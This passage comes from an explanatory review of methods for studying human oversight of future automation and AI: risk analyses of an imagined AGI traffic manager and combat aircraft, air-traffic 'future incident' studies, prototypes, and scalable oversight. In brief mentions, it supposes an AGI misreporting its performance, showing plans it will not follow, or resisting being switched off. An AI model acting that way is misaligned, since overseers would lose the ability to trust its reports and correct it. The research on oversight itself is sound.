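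To predict how the controllers' work would change, an analyst has to go beyond the published table. For example, MILTON might send lorries through a small town at night to relieve a motorway. If the controllers can't see the plan, they hear about it from angry residents and have to work out MILTON's reasons while the lorries are on the road. If the plan appears on a screen, somebody has to read it, along with every other plan MILTON makes that night. The broken link helps the analyst see that the designers must decide which plans need a person's approval and how long MILTON must wait for it, but it doesn't settle either question.

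### An imagined combat aircraft

Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, used both methods on an imagined combat aircraft with an AGI in place of a crew. They modelled the system as an abstraction hierarchy for Broken Nodes and as networks for Broken Links, and sorted the risks into five categories:

- *sub-optimal performance* risks, in which the system does its job badly
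- *goal alignment* risks, in which it pursues its goals at the expense of other values
- *super-intelligence* risks, in which it becomes too intelligent for people to manage
- *over-control* risks
- *enfeeblement* risks

The last three concern the human controllers most directly. Enfeeblement usually means that people come to depend on AI and lose their own abilities, which is Bainbridge's concern about operators' skills on a larger scale. Over-control suggests the opposite mistake, in which people restrict the system so tightly that it cannot do its job. Fixing one can make the other worse. For example, controllers who had to approve every manoeuvre would stay in practice, but the aircraft might react too slowly to survive.

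Salmon and colleagues thought existing defence design processes could deal with most of the performance risks, but conventional safety management had never had to handle goal alignment or super-intelligence risks. The group had already reached a similar conclusion using Broken Nodes alone in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022). They judged that the most critical risks came from an AGI that pursued its goals at the expense of other values or outgrew human management, not from poor performance. Read, Salmon and colleagues (2023) applied three methods to the aircraft in *Summoning the demon?* and agreed.

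This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same eight researchers wrote the MILTON study and all three papers on the aircraft, so they probably brought the same expectations to each. Broken Nodes also requires the analyst to ask what happens when a system pursues one goal at the expense of the others, so it will nearly always find risks of that kind, but it cannot show how likely they are.

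### What a broken link leaves out

Oversight can fail even when all the information reaches the overseers. Most of Anthropic's paid testers failed to refuse the dangerous command on their screens, and an analyst who looked only for missing information would have found nothing wrong. Overseers may also lack the time or knowledge to use what they receive, and a very capable AI will probably make both problems worse.

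Information can also be false. McLean and colleagues considered that MILTON might withhold figures that made it look bad, such as rising crash numbers. But removing a link represents missing information, which controllers may notice more easily than a plausible plan that MILTON will not follow. An analyst can cover this by asking what would happen if the information in each link were wrong, late or too long to read, though this makes the list of risks several times longer.

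The MILTON analysis also left out most of the links between people. The agent network had 546 links, but McLean and colleagues examined only those connected to MILTON, about 31 by their own connectivity figures. They acknowledge that this covered only a subset of the risks. They did not examine what would happen if the controllers failed to warn the police or the government that they had lost track of MILTON's plans. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a framework for the risks of AI agents at work, includes relations between people. For instance, managers may judge workers against targets that an AI has set, and responsibility may be spread so widely that workers cannot contest a decision.

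Analysts break one link at a time, although accidents usually have several causes. Stanton and Harvey recommend studying several failures at once. For MILTON's 31 links, that would mean considering 465 pairs, and groups of three would add more.

### Can anyone check the results?

All the results depend on what the analysts assumed about the AI. MILTON's 41 kinds of information include its "imagination", its "awareness" and threats to it, because the researchers expected an AGI to have such things. They also drew on earlier writing about AGI, some of which predicts that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to stop people from switching it off. When self-preservation then appears among the risks, it follows from that assumption and isn't new evidence that an AGI would behave this way.

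McLean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. They reply that they had to imagine the system because AGI did not exist, that the team included developers of the method and people with long experience of road safety, and that there were no experts on AGI traffic management to consult. It is fair to say they had to imagine the system, but the lack of experts is a less convincing defence, because traffic controllers and AI developers could have criticised the parts they knew about.

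Researchers could also test the methods without waiting for AGI. They could test reliability by giving several teams the same description of MILTON and comparing the lists they produce. They could test validity by analysing a system about to enter service and later comparing the predicted risks with the incidents that occur. Stanton and Harvey offer a much weaker check. Their expert confirmed that pilots differ in what they report to the duty holder, which gives the method some "face validity". The problem also applies beyond these two methods. The *International AI Safety Report* lists the validity, reliability and practicality of risk assessment for general-purpose AI as a major gap in the evidence.

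Stanton and Harvey want to make analysts aware of breakdowns that could happen. They don't claim to predict accidents, and they accept that a network can be useful even if it is incomplete. The methods do fairly well by that standard, because an analyst who works through every link is less likely to overlook a dull but important one than a group that lists whatever risks come to mind.

### From a long list to controls

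No company can act on 363 risks at once, and the studies provide little basis for choosing between them. McLean and colleagues calculated which agents were best connected, and personal apps, the police and social media ranked highest. The human controllers scored low, and only three of the 33 agents received information from fewer others. A planner who ranked the risks by connectedness would therefore neglect the people responsible for keeping MILTON under control. The researchers also marked each risk that could stop MILTON or the road system from learning and improving, but they marked 362 of the 363.

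Probabilities would help rank the risks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts a method of estimating the likelihood and severity of harm for use with advanced AI, and includes techniques for handling uncertainty. Estimates for a system nobody has built would rest on judgement, and the air traffic programme showed how misleading an exact figure can be. Rough estimates could still separate the risks that need attention now from those that can wait.

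Work on controls has started, though much of it is still plans and frameworks. UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* describes a three-year project to design and test controls on the developers, inside the AGI, and in the wider system around it. For MILTON's missing plans, a control on the developers could require them to demonstrate the plan display before release. A control inside MILTON could stop it from acting on a plan it has not displayed. In the wider system, a regulator could compare a sample of MILTON's actions with the plans it had displayed, which might also catch false plans.

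*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) is a guide for safety and risk managers tracing how people could lose control of a particular AI system. It builds on STAMP, a way of modelling who controls what in a system, which McLean and colleagues also used for the existing roads. Analysts using STPA, the associated hazard analysis, ask what happens if a controller never gives a command, gives it wrongly, or gives it at the wrong time. This covers some failures that Broken Links misses.

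A designer of oversight could shorten the list by starting with the links that end at an overseer and dealing first with the risks that remain under several assumptions about the AI. The designer would still need help from people who do the work. Stanton and Harvey wrote that their method's success depends on involving the people the failures would affect and those who could apply the remedies, but the researchers who imagined MILTON involved neither group.

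## Future incidents: asking practitioners to handle failures in a system not yet built

Analysts who break a model of a future system can list what might go wrong, but they have to guess how people would respond. In the mid-1990s, researchers studying plans for US air traffic put invented failures, called *future incidents*, to working controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers. (A dispatcher plans an airline's flights from the ground and shares responsibility for their safety with the pilots.)

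### Free flight

The proposed system was *free flight*. According to the National Research Council, airlines began pressing for it in 1994 because air traffic control made flights take longer and use more fuel. Aircraft had to follow fixed airways that were rarely the shortest route, crews needed a controller's permission to change route, and controllers had to space aircraft widely because radar was imprecise. Under free flight, crews would choose their own route and speed as they flew. Controllers would restrict them only where safety, airport capacity or closed airspace required it, and only for as long as the problem lasted.

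The idea combined two changes that later had very different outcomes. With *free routing*, an airline plans the route it prefers before departure. With *free manoeuvring*, crews also change course in the air and keep clear of each other without instructions from the ground, using satellite navigation and a cockpit display of nearby traffic. Controllers would manage by exception, taking over when crews could not resolve a conflict or the airspace got too busy. Planners had not agreed how much authority controllers would have. In some versions they could veto a manoeuvre beforehand, while in others they would only watch until a situation became dangerous.

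### Building an incident

A future incident has to be believable even though the system it takes place in does not exist yet. In 1996 Dekker described how to write one by combining difficulties that do not depend on technology with the proposed equipment and procedures. The researchers used radio failures, thunderstorms blocking routes, clear-air turbulence, loss of cabin pressure and a priority request for mid-air refuelling. These can happen under any system, so the researchers did not have to guess whether they would still occur. Controllers, pilots, dispatchers and airline safety officers helped choose the weak points but did not take part in the studies afterwards.

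Smith, McCoy and colleagues (1996) report in *Human-Centered Technologies and Procedures for Future Air Traffic Management* that the wider project involved 40 practitioners. In interviews, some experts discussed how likely an event was and what they would do about it. Some groups read a formal investigation report that described a hypothetical incident as if it had already happened, then discussed how the system could have prevented it. Role-playing groups received the background, the rules and the first sign of trouble, then played out the rest on a board with movable aircraft. None of these methods needed working software. When participants wanted a tool, the researchers asked them to describe what it would have to do, so the sessions produced requirements as well as problems.

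### An aircraft without a radio

Dekker and Woods describe one role-playing session in detail. The participants were four air traffic controllers with nearly 14 years' experience on average, a dispatcher with 10 and a pilot with 32. Beforehand they learned the rules of free flight from faked pages from future controllers' handbooks and official circulars, the kind of material they normally used to learn new rules. They then gathered in front of a still picture of a future radar screen. The researchers explained the traffic as one controller does to another at a shift change, then introduced the failure.

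Two streams of traffic were crossing, and a wave of rush-hour traffic was about to arrive. One aircraft had just reported that it was starting to climb when it began transmitting the code for radio failure. Its altitude reporting had failed too, so nobody knew at what altitude it would level off. The flight plan showed it heading for its home base, where its airline could repair it, but the crew might prefer the nearest suitable airport. The participants discussed what to do and drew possible movements on the picture. The researchers set no time limit because they wanted the participants to consider as many developments as possible.

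The controllers first looked for evidence. The last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but one of them pointed out that the aircraft could by now be at 37,000. They disagreed about where it would go, and when one controller described the crew's likely procedure, the pilot did not believe it. Another suggested calling the airline, which might be monitoring the engines and could tell from their power whether the aircraft was climbing, but a colleague objected that this would take too much coordination. Dekker and Woods point out that people in such a system may have all the necessary information between them but fail to put it together in time.

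The participants then considered four interventions, each weaker than the one before:

1. Take every incoming aircraft under *positive control*, which means giving each one instructions, and keep them five miles apart. The others protested that this would be "a mad scramble" for whoever suddenly had to control them all, and that five miles might be twice the spacing needed.
2. Leave the crews free but make them announce every move. One controller replied that somebody dealing with an emergency would have no attention to spare for the announcements.
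3. Take control of only the first few aircraft in the wave. Nobody could tell what the free aircraft behind them would do, and one controller warned that this might bring aircraft together.
4. Warn the incoming crews about the silent aircraft. Since nobody knew its altitude or its plans, the warning would contain little that they could use.

At that point one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another said that the incoming crews could see the silent aircraft better on their own collision avoidance displays. The controllers' job was to handle exceptions, but they had persuaded themselves not to handle this one. Their reason was doubtful, because those displays depend on the other aircraft's altitude reports, which this aircraft had stopped sending.

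### When, how broadly and how deeply

The radio failure was an anomaly in Dekker and Woods's terms, and everyone in the room noticed it at once. The participants never settled whether it was also an exception, because that depended on how well the crew that had lost its radio and the crews around it would cope.

The participants had to choose when to intervene, how broadly (how many aircraft to take over) and how deeply (how much freedom to take from each). These choices constrain each other. A controller who intervenes early does not know which aircraft the problem will affect, so has to restrict many. That slows traffic, overloads the controller and annoys pilots who can see no reason for it. If the controller waits, it becomes clear which aircraft matter, but there is only time to instruct a few, and those few need detailed orders. Controlled and free aircraft then share the same airspace,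 which the participants wanted to avoid.

Dekker and Woods call this a *double bind*, because early intervention is hard to justify and late intervention is hard to carry out. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics The Fallacies of Free Flight* (2000) quotes a similar remark about early experience with the new freedoms, that a restriction may seem unnecessary early in a flight, "but you then hit a wall at a later point."

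A developer supervising ten coding agents could face the same choice if one agent starts to change a file that the others rely on. Pausing all ten delays their work needlessly if the change is harmless, but waiting for a test to fail means untangling the work of every agent that has built on the change. The choice is easier in software because the developer can usually go back to an earlier version.

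### Why alarms and experience may not help

A computer could watch for conflicts and call the controller when one looked likely. Dekker and Woods argue that this only moves the decision about when to intervene into the alarm's threshold. If the threshold is low, the alarm often sounds before there is anything worth acting on, and if it is high, the controller takes over when the situation is already deteriorating. Control also passes entirely from the machine to the person at the alarm, so a controller who sees what is wrong with the machine's plan can correct it only by taking over. Claude Code's practice of returning every decision to the user after three blocked actions in a row has the same weakness. Designers face a similar problem in reverse when they build automation to relieve a busy controller. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, from Delft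 University of Technology, treats as difficult questions both when such a system should step in and when it should give control back.

Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine keep reporting how much effort it needs to keep things on target, and why, so that the person can ask questions and get involved gradually. This would help where the machine can detect its own difficulty, as a conflict-detection program might by counting the safe manoeuvres still available. But an AI agent that has misunderstood its task may report no problems.

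Controllers would not necessarily learn from experience when to intervene, either. Suppose a controller waits too long and two aircraft pass uncomfortably close. After that scare, the controller intervenes earlier. When an early intervention works, the aircraft stay safely apart whether or not a conflict was coming, so the controller never finds out whether it was necessary. The controller may then gradually go back to waiting longer, until the next scare. Dekker and Woods based their account of this cycle on conversations with practitioners and did not measure it.

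Blame could also determine when controllers intervene, whatever the evidence. One controller told Smith and colleagues that if controllers were charged with an error whenever free-flying aircraft came too close, they would have to take control early instead of waiting for the crews to resolve the problem. Under such a rule, much of free flight might disappear in practice even though the official procedures still allowed it.

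### How much one session can show

Dekker and Woods rate their own studies highly on both their conditions for validity, which are representative problems and expert participants. The radio failure was realistic, but a method that starts from difficulties common to every system may miss failures that only the new equipment could produce, such as an aircraft broadcasting the wrong position.

The session involved only four controllers and one incident, and the researchers chose incidents to expose weaknesses. It can show that the job may be impossible in some situations, but not how often those situations would arise. The same connection between the three choices appeared in the other sessions, on turbulence, thunderstorms and loss of cabin pressure, so it is less likely to be due to chance. But no group handled the radio failure under the existing rules for comparison, so it is hard to tell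 how much of the trouble was due to free flight and how much would come with any radio failure.

The lack of time pressure could have biased the result in either direction. Real controllers would have had much less time to think, but they would also have had a live radar screen, and a few minutes of updates might have shown which way the silent aircraft was turning. A group can also keep rejecting options, while a controller with aircraft approaching has to pick one. The participants' withdrawal may therefore be partly due to the format.

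The lack of practice matters more. Dekker and Woods expect training to help only marginally and not to remove the dilemma. They are partly right, since controllers who wait for evidence have less time left to intervene. But nobody trained the participants, so the study did not test how much training would help. The severity of the dilemma also depends on what controllers are able to do. In one of the other sessions, controllers found it easier to tell aircraft in general where not to go than to tell each one where to go. Closing a block of airspace is quick and takes little freedom from each crew, so a controller could do it early. Better tools might therefore ease the dilemma even if training does not.

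### Measuring the passive monitor

In a paper published in 2001, Metzger and Parasuraman measured one part of the problem, how late a monitor notices trouble. Fewer than 20 certified controllers took part. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a summary of the paper, explains that each controller handled simulated traffic in two roles. In the active role they looked for potential conflicts and gave instructions to resolve them, while in the monitoring role they only clicked a button when they noticed one, much as they would under free flight. The researchers disguised the traffic and reused it, so that differences in performance would come from the role.

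With an average of 11 aircraft, the controllers did no worse as monitors than as active controllers, but with 17 they noticed conflicts almost two minutes later as monitors. That is a serious delay, because the National Research Council expected the time available for resolving a conflict to range from a minute or two to half an hour. The delay also occurred in the kind of dense traffic that free flight was supposed to make possible.

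The role had no significant effect on how many conflicts they missed. That depended mostly on traffic. They missed about 65 per cent of conflicts when traffic was heavy and 15 per cent when it was moderate. Monitoring did not significantly reduce their mental workload either, although planners had promised that it would.

These results support Dekker and Woods's expectation that an exception manager will often be late. But the monitors never had to intervene, so the experiment could not test the choice between acting early and late. The controllers were also unused to airspace without fixed routes, and practice might shorten the delay. A 1997 simulation by Endsley and colleagues, which the National Research Council describes, compared different divisions of authority. When pilots had the most authority, aircraft came too close to each other more often and controllers were less aware of what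 the traffic was doing.

### What became of free flight

In 1998 the National Research Council recommended "extreme caution" about giving pilots more authority to keep their aircraft apart. It preferred to leave that authority on the ground and give controllers better tools. It also recommended relying heavily on walking practitioners through scenarios, and cited the same research group's work as an example. Research on free manoeuvring continued. *Impact of Free Maneuvering Aircraft on Ground-Side Operations in Mixed Airspace*, by Lee, Prevot and colleagues, describes one example, a joint simulation by two NASA centres of free-manoeuvring aircraft flying among controlled ones.

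Free routing arrived in 1995, when the Federal Aviation Administration began to let airlines file the routes they preferred, within limits, and its traffic managers stepped in only when they saw a problem. Smith, Billings and colleagues (1999), in *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System*, examined five months of one airline's flights under this programme and concluded that it saved a significant amount of fuel overall, but less than it could have. Dispatchers now chose the routes but did not know where traffic would build up, and one compared the job to "shooting ducks in the dark." Of 267 regular flights, 94 routinely burned more fuel than predicted.

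Flights from Los Angeles to Dallas show how this happened. The airline filed a northern route, but at busy times too many aircraft were due to arrive that way, so traffic managers moved some of them to the standard southern route in mid-flight. This happened to more than a third of the observed flights due in the midday rush, and on average the diverted aircraft burned more fuel than if the airline had planned the southern route from the start. The managers intervened late and with only a few aircraft, much as the double bind would suggest, though the consequence was extra fuel use. Unlike the conflicts in Dekker and Woods's cycle, these traffic jams recurred and left records. Smith and colleagues therefore proposed showing the airlines where jams regularly formed, so that dispatchers could learn to avoid them.

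European airlines can also now fly more direct routes, in what planners call free route airspace. But most traffic still follows predictable routes, according to *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022), and controllers still direct it. In *Monitoring* (2022), CANSO, the air traffic industry's association, describes air traffic control as relying heavily on moment-to-moment human decisions and asks whether pushing people into a monitoring role is right.

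Free manoeuvring never became normal practice for airliners, so nobody has seen controllers do the job that Dekker and Woods studied. Their warning may have been correct, and warnings like it may have helped to stop the plan, but we cannot confirm either from the outcome.

### Dividing flights instead of tasks

More recent research divides the work differently. The Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, is developing a system in which a computer would fully control simple flights and people would keep the complicated ones. Controllers would still practise their skills every day, which answers one of Bainbridge's main worries. For a doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij (2025) ran experiments with Maastricht's own controllers to study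 how to decide which flights go to the computer.

In the first simulator experiment, the controllers could hand over any flights they liked, and they mostly ignored the computer's suggestions. Most rejected a division by area, with the computer in charge of one sector and a person in charge of the next. They preferred to divide flights by how much each one interacted with other traffic. A later, more realistic experiment compared that division with a simpler one based on traffic flows. Controllers again preferred to divide by interaction, which was also slightly more efficient.

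The Maastricht plan deliberately creates the mixture of control that Dekker and Woods's participants wanted to avoid. This creates a particular difficulty, the *mixed conflict*, in which the computer controls one aircraft and a person controls the other. De Rooij concluded that, to reduce mixed conflicts, the computer should be able to give the same instructions as a controller and should follow the same agreements with neighbouring centres. In the first experiment, controllers seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had delegated, which de Rooij and colleagues expect to make mixed conflicts harder to detect and resolve. Controllers would remain responsible for every flight in their area, so they would still manage the computer's flights by exception.

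The dissertation excluded failures of the automation. That is reasonable for a study of how to divide the flights, but it leaves the hardest part of the controller's job untested. A future incident could explore that part with little effort. Researchers could show Maastricht controllers a radar picture on which the computer controls half the flights, tell them that it has stopped giving instructions, and ask what they would do first. While the centre can still change the design, the discussion could reveal what controllers would need to know about the computer's flights, though it would not measure how quickly they could recover.

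## Staged prototypes: from field observation to the laboratory

To find out how quickly the Maastricht controllers could recover, researchers would need a working simulation of the new system. Building one takes far more effort than discussing a picture, but it lets participants do the future job instead of imagining it. In *Unravelling future thinking*, a review of the psychology of how people think about the future, Colin, Martin and colleagues (2021) report that people picture distant events less concretely than near ones, which biases their predictions, and have trouble picturing tools that do not exist. A prototype gives them something to use. It can be a finished program, a set of paper forms or a screen with no working software behind it, as long as researchers can watch people use it.

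### Prototypes as hypotheses

Woods regards a design as a hypothesis about how a tool will shape people's thinking and cooperation. That hypothesis can be wrong, so builders should predict what people will do differently with a prototype and decide before testing it what result would count against the prediction. Suppose a company builds a screen that summarises each coding agent's work, and expects reviewers to find as many faults as before in half the time. If they find fewer faults, the prediction has failed, even if they like the screen.

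NASA's Ames Research Center tried to extend SPIFe, a scheduling program made for mission planners, to crews managing their own day. The attempt failed, according to *Review of Advanced Informatics and Display Systems for Extravehicular Activity Operations* by Elston, Keller and colleagues. Crews needed a mobile tool they could share, and the centre developed a new one, Playbook.

A prediction can also be only partly right. In a test of software for planning astronauts' walking routes, operators performed better when the software did more of the planning, but they were less aware of the situation, which suggested that they had become complacent. A team that measured only performance would have counted the added automation as a success.

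Refuting a design is seldom simple, because a prototype can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea behind it, such as a confusing menu or too little training for its users. It can also succeed because it is new, or because the researchers compared it with a poor alternative. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time, which is much easier in a laboratory than in a real workplace.

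### Three settings

Miller and Feigh organised their spacewalk study around three settings for observing work, adapted from Woods.

| Setting | What researchers control | What they lose | In the spacewalk study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural work | Little beyond what they watch | Repeatability, and any sight of the future tools | Real spacewalks and archive footage |
| Staged world | The imagined mission, its rules and some of the equipment | Clean comparisons, because many things vary at once | Rehearsed missions under water and on lava fields |
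| Stripped-down ("spartan") laboratory | Tasks, timing, tools and participants | Most of the colleagues, interruptions and consequences | Simulated spacewalks at two workstations |

Researchers have tended to work in either real workplaces or laboratories, and few have tried to connect the two. Miller and Feigh tried to do so by carrying the same requirements from a real workplace, through a staged world, to the laboratory. They first modelled Mission Control to list what a spacewalk's supervisor needs to know and decide. They then looked for those needs in imagined missions in the staged world, and tested tools against a few of them in the laboratory.

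A laboratory test has to preserve the difficulty of the work. A developer who reviews agents' code may have forty changes waiting and a colleague asking questions. If the test presents one change and allows unlimited time, it removes the pressure that the new tool was meant to relieve. Researchers cannot reproduce everything, so they have to choose which problems to simulate and persuade practitioners that they have chosen well. Miller and Feigh found no well-defined method for tracking the assumptions this involves. They also consider it an open problem to find performance measures that work in both staged worlds and laboratories, which makes it hard to tell whether a laboratory result has held up in the field.

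### Rehearsing Mars under water and on lava

NASA already ran field programmes in which people rehearsed future missions on Earth, so Miller and Feigh joined three of them instead of building their own. The Pavilion Lake Research Project and NEEMO sent crews underwater, where divers can simulate weightlessness. BASALT sent crews across lava fields to do the kind of geology and biology they might do on Mars. All three programmes examined how crews could work with delayed communications.

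The researchers helped plan the crews' timelines and supplied a simulated life support display. During the rehearsals, they either took part or watched in silence. Miller spent more than 175 hours in such simulations, according to Feigh, Miller and Pittman (2018) in *Working in Space*.

The field programmes produced evidence that the models could not, including on whether one crew member inside the spacecraft could take over so much of Mission Control's work. Elston and colleagues report that, after trials in NEEMO and BASALT, researchers suggested splitting the job between two people, one of whom would support the science. Crews also found voice messages unacceptable over long delays and preferred text, so a design that copied the present voice link would not have suited them.

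But the programmes concentrated on their own scientific aims, and Miller and Feigh write that this strongly affected what anyone could observe. Crews on land also had no real life support system to manage, although they could practise watching an oxygen supply they didn't depend on.

### Paper against software

For the laboratory, the team built two workstations for the crew member inside. The baseline showed what the job would be like with today's tools. It had paper timelines and procedures, a voice link to the astronauts outside, and text messages to Mission Control that took five minutes to arrive. The other workstation ran Marvin, new software that combined the timeline with life support readings. The user ticked off each step as the astronauts finished it, and Marvin calculated their progress and remaining spare time.

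A simulated spacewalk that ran exactly to plan would barely test a timeline tool. The researchers therefore measured how much the Apollo astronauts' work on the Moon had varied, in both timing and tasks, and used the results to shape their scenarios. On Apollo 14, for example, the crew lost their bearings on an unexpectedly hard walk and gave up their plan to reach the rim of Cone Crater. Miller told Georgia Tech that the Apollo trends provided "realistic bounds" for future missions.

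The bounds may still be too narrow or too wide. Elston and colleagues point out that the Apollo record does not reflect modern equipment, so the same task might now take a different amount of time. Apollo crews could also speak to Houston with a delay of little more than a second, and a crew that has to solve its own problems could fall further behind.

Each session involved a researcher, two people playing the astronauts, and one participant. Some conversations were unscripted, while others followed a script so that every participant received certain information at the same point. The participants were new to spacewalks and spent as much time in training as in the test. Miller and Feigh chose novices because nobody had formally defined the future job and because they thought novices would help show the limits of crew performance. The test covered only the alert and observation steps of the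 decision ladder.

Participants did better with Marvin on nearly every performance measure. Of those who used the paper workstation, 64 per cent rated it only "slightly" effective for managing tasks, whereas participants rated Marvin "very" or "extremely" effective in several key areas. The summary by Feigh and colleagues, written for general readers, gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the differences. According to Elston and colleagues, the journal paper on the comparison also found that some constraints identified by cognitive work analysis mattered more than others, which supports testing the most important ones first.

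Software is plausibly better than mental arithmetic and paper for one busy person, but the paper tools were a weak comparison because they came from a system in which a large team in Houston shared the work. The announcement of Miller's thesis, Georgia Tech's *Ph.D. Thesis Defense* (2017), describes the experiment as a test of both the requirements and the designs. It seems much better suited to testing the designs, because both workstations met the same requirements, so a difference between them cannot show whether those requirements were right. A third workstation that left out one requirement would have tested the requirements better. The comparison also could not show whether a crew could safely do without Houston.

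Marvin's display also stayed quiet unless something triggered an alert, a design pilots call a "dark cockpit". This kind of management by exception depends on the alerts being right. An attentive novice in a first simulation is unlikely to show how a crew member would behave after fifty quiet spacewalks.

### The missing return to the field

Miller and Feigh acknowledge that they did not fully attempt the step from the laboratory back to the staged world. The software had been tried on coral reefs and lava flows as well as in the laboratory, according to Hurtling through Space's *Marvin* (2018), a blog post by the programmer who built the software. But the work did not include a complete round, in which laboratory results change the design and field crews then try the new version. Nobody therefore knows whether the advantage over paper would hold when a science team changes its requests or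 a second crew member works at the next desk.

Flight controllers have used part of the idea on real spacewalks at the International Space Station since November 2022. Their program, Maestro, compares planned with actual progress and lets them rearrange procedures as they go. But its users are on the ground, where there is still a large team. Elston and colleagues describe digital support for the crew as limited to isolated, failed attempts. The prediction about the crew member inside has not yet been tested in space.

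### A hidden person in place of the machine

Marvin had to work before anyone could test it. In a *Wizard-of-Oz* prototype, a hidden person plays the machine, so researchers can study how people react to abilities that nobody has programmed yet. The name comes from the story in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man behind a curtain.

For example, a company might want an assistant that watches ten coding agents and tells the developer which one needs attention. Before building it, researchers could put an experienced engineer in another room to read the agents' logs and type the warnings. The developer would see the warnings but not the engineer. The researchers could watch whether the developer acts on a warning, asks for the reason, or stops checking the agents that haven't triggered one.

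The hidden engineer needs strict rules about what the imagined assistant can see, how fast it answers and what mistakes it makes. Otherwise the engineer, trying to be helpful, will guess what the developer means and prevent misunderstandings that software would have caused. The method also works badly for an AI that is faster or more knowledgeable than any available person, so studying one requires a different kind of experiment.

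Researchers can avoid some of these problems by writing the machine's answers in advance. Every participant then encounters the same mistakes, much as Anthropic's paid testers all encountered a dangerous command. But a scripted machine cannot respond to anything unexpected, so this method works better for a tool that gives verdicts than for an agent that holds a conversation.

### Staging two futures

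A prototype normally represents one version of the future, although Woods and Dekker warned that there are always several. Salovaara and Vahvelainen (2025), in *Triangulating on Possible Futures*, tried staging two. They asked 13 people with some background in business or economics to imagine themselves as freelancers five to ten years from now. The participants read news articles and judged whether each would raise or lower a company's share price, with an AI giving its own verdict. They judged 18 articles for one company in an imagined morning and 18 for another in an imagined afternoon.

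One company represented the "MyData" future, in which AI helps workers develop. Participants could form their own opinion before asking for the AI's, keep private notes and compare their answers with colleagues'. The other company represented the "CorpoCapitalist" future, in which workers train the AI until it no longer needs correcting. There, the AI's verdict was always on the screen, and participants earned points for explaining why they disagreed with it.

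The researchers had chosen all the verdicts and written the explanations with ChatGPT beforehand, so no AI was running in either future. They made three verdicts wrong in each set of 18.

| Result | MyData | CorpoCapitalist |
|---|---|---|
| Saw working with the AI as an opportunity, not a threat | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Felt they had a high level of control | 9 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Attitude to using the system (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 4.79 |
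| Agreed with the AI's sensible verdicts | 69% | 75% |
| Agreed with its wrong verdicts | 56% | 59% |

The effect of performance tracking evidently depended on what the company used it for. In MyData, participants treated it as a chance to learn. In the other future, they treated similar tracking as a game, and some tried harder to find the AI's mistakes because they earned points for it. If Salovaara and Vahvelainen had staged only MyData, they might have made the response they saw there their main finding and expected it to apply widely.

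Participants liked working with AI in both futures, and the researchers consider this finding more broadly plausible because the futures shared it. But the futures also shared the same 13 participants, task and faked AI, and Salovaara and Vahvelainen accept that a shared finding may reflect an irrelevant similarity like these. Participants may also have found it easier to be optimistic about a company that hoped to eliminate their jobs because they didn't depend on it for their income.

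The difference in control is suggestive, but its statistical significance depends on the choice of test. It is significant by the study's test, but an exact version of that test, which suits small samples better, gives a p-value of at least 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong verdicts in both futures, and most did not mention noticing any mistakes. This is the most worrying result for oversight, though the researchers hardly discuss it. The study cannot show whether letting people decide first helped protect them, because the two acceptance rates, 56 and 59 per cent, differ by a single judgement out of 39. Share prices are also hard to predict from one article, so some participants may have found a wrong verdict reasonable.

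Salovaara and Vahvelainen suggest two other ways to combine futures. Researchers can put two conflicting trends into one imagined world, or try the same technology with different users or in different places. They expect a second version of a prototype to cost much less than the first, since researchers can reuse most of the material. A company planning for AI-written code could have reviewers use the same summary screen at today's volume of changes and again at five times that volume. If the reviewers read carefully at one volume and skimmed at the other, the company would know its forecast depends on volume.

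### What a short study misses

People change how they work as they get used to a tool, as Roscoe's pilots did with the Boeing 767. Salovaara and Vahvelainen's participants had already found several ways to handle an AI verdict they could not switch off. Some tried not to look at it, some read it as a summary of the article, some went back and forth between the two, and some assumed it was wrong. A single session cannot show which of these habits would last over thousands of articles.

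Even testing a tool in its real setting may not show whether people will adopt it. Astronauts tried an electronic checklist worn on the spacesuit cuff in four Space Shuttle flight experiments, but NASA never adopted it for spacewalks. Elston and colleagues think the benefits were probably too small at the time.

Skills fade too slowly for most experiments to measure the loss. Salovaara and Vahvelainen built their scenario partly around the risk that workers would gradually lose their skills to AI, but judging 36 articles takes too little time for that to happen. Researchers could instead recruit people who have used a similar tool for months and test them without it, as the Polish colonoscopy study did in effect. This is possible only if a similar tool already exists.

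Researchers also set participants' workload, whereas a real employer may raise it as soon as a tool saves time. Researchers can imitate such an increase by adding tasks until performance suffers. This would measure how much spare capacity the tool creates, but not how much of it managers would leave unused.

Choosing participants is hard because nobody has done the future job. Experts have skills that later overseers may lack, and habits formed by the old tools. Novices have fewer such habits, but may not notice when a prototype leaves out something essential. Miller and Feigh's novices could show that Marvin was easier than paper for a beginner, but an experienced flight controller might have needed less help with the timeline and spotted a misleading reading sooner. Testing both groups on the same planted faults would help to separate the quality of the tool from the skill of its users.

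## Stand-ins for AI that knows more than its overseers

In an experiment, a hidden engineer can play an assistant that watches coding agents, but not an AI that knows more than every engineer. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have therefore weakened the overseer. They ask someone to supervise a model that already knows more than that person does, and use this gap to imitate the larger one they expect between future AI and its overseers. A *stand-in* is whoever or whatever takes the place of the future AI or its overseer in these experiments. It can be a person, a weaker model, or a judge who is not allowed to see some of the evidence.

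Most of these experiments test methods of *scalable oversight*, which are supposed to let people judge AI output correctly when the AI knows more than they do.

### Sandwiching and human debaters

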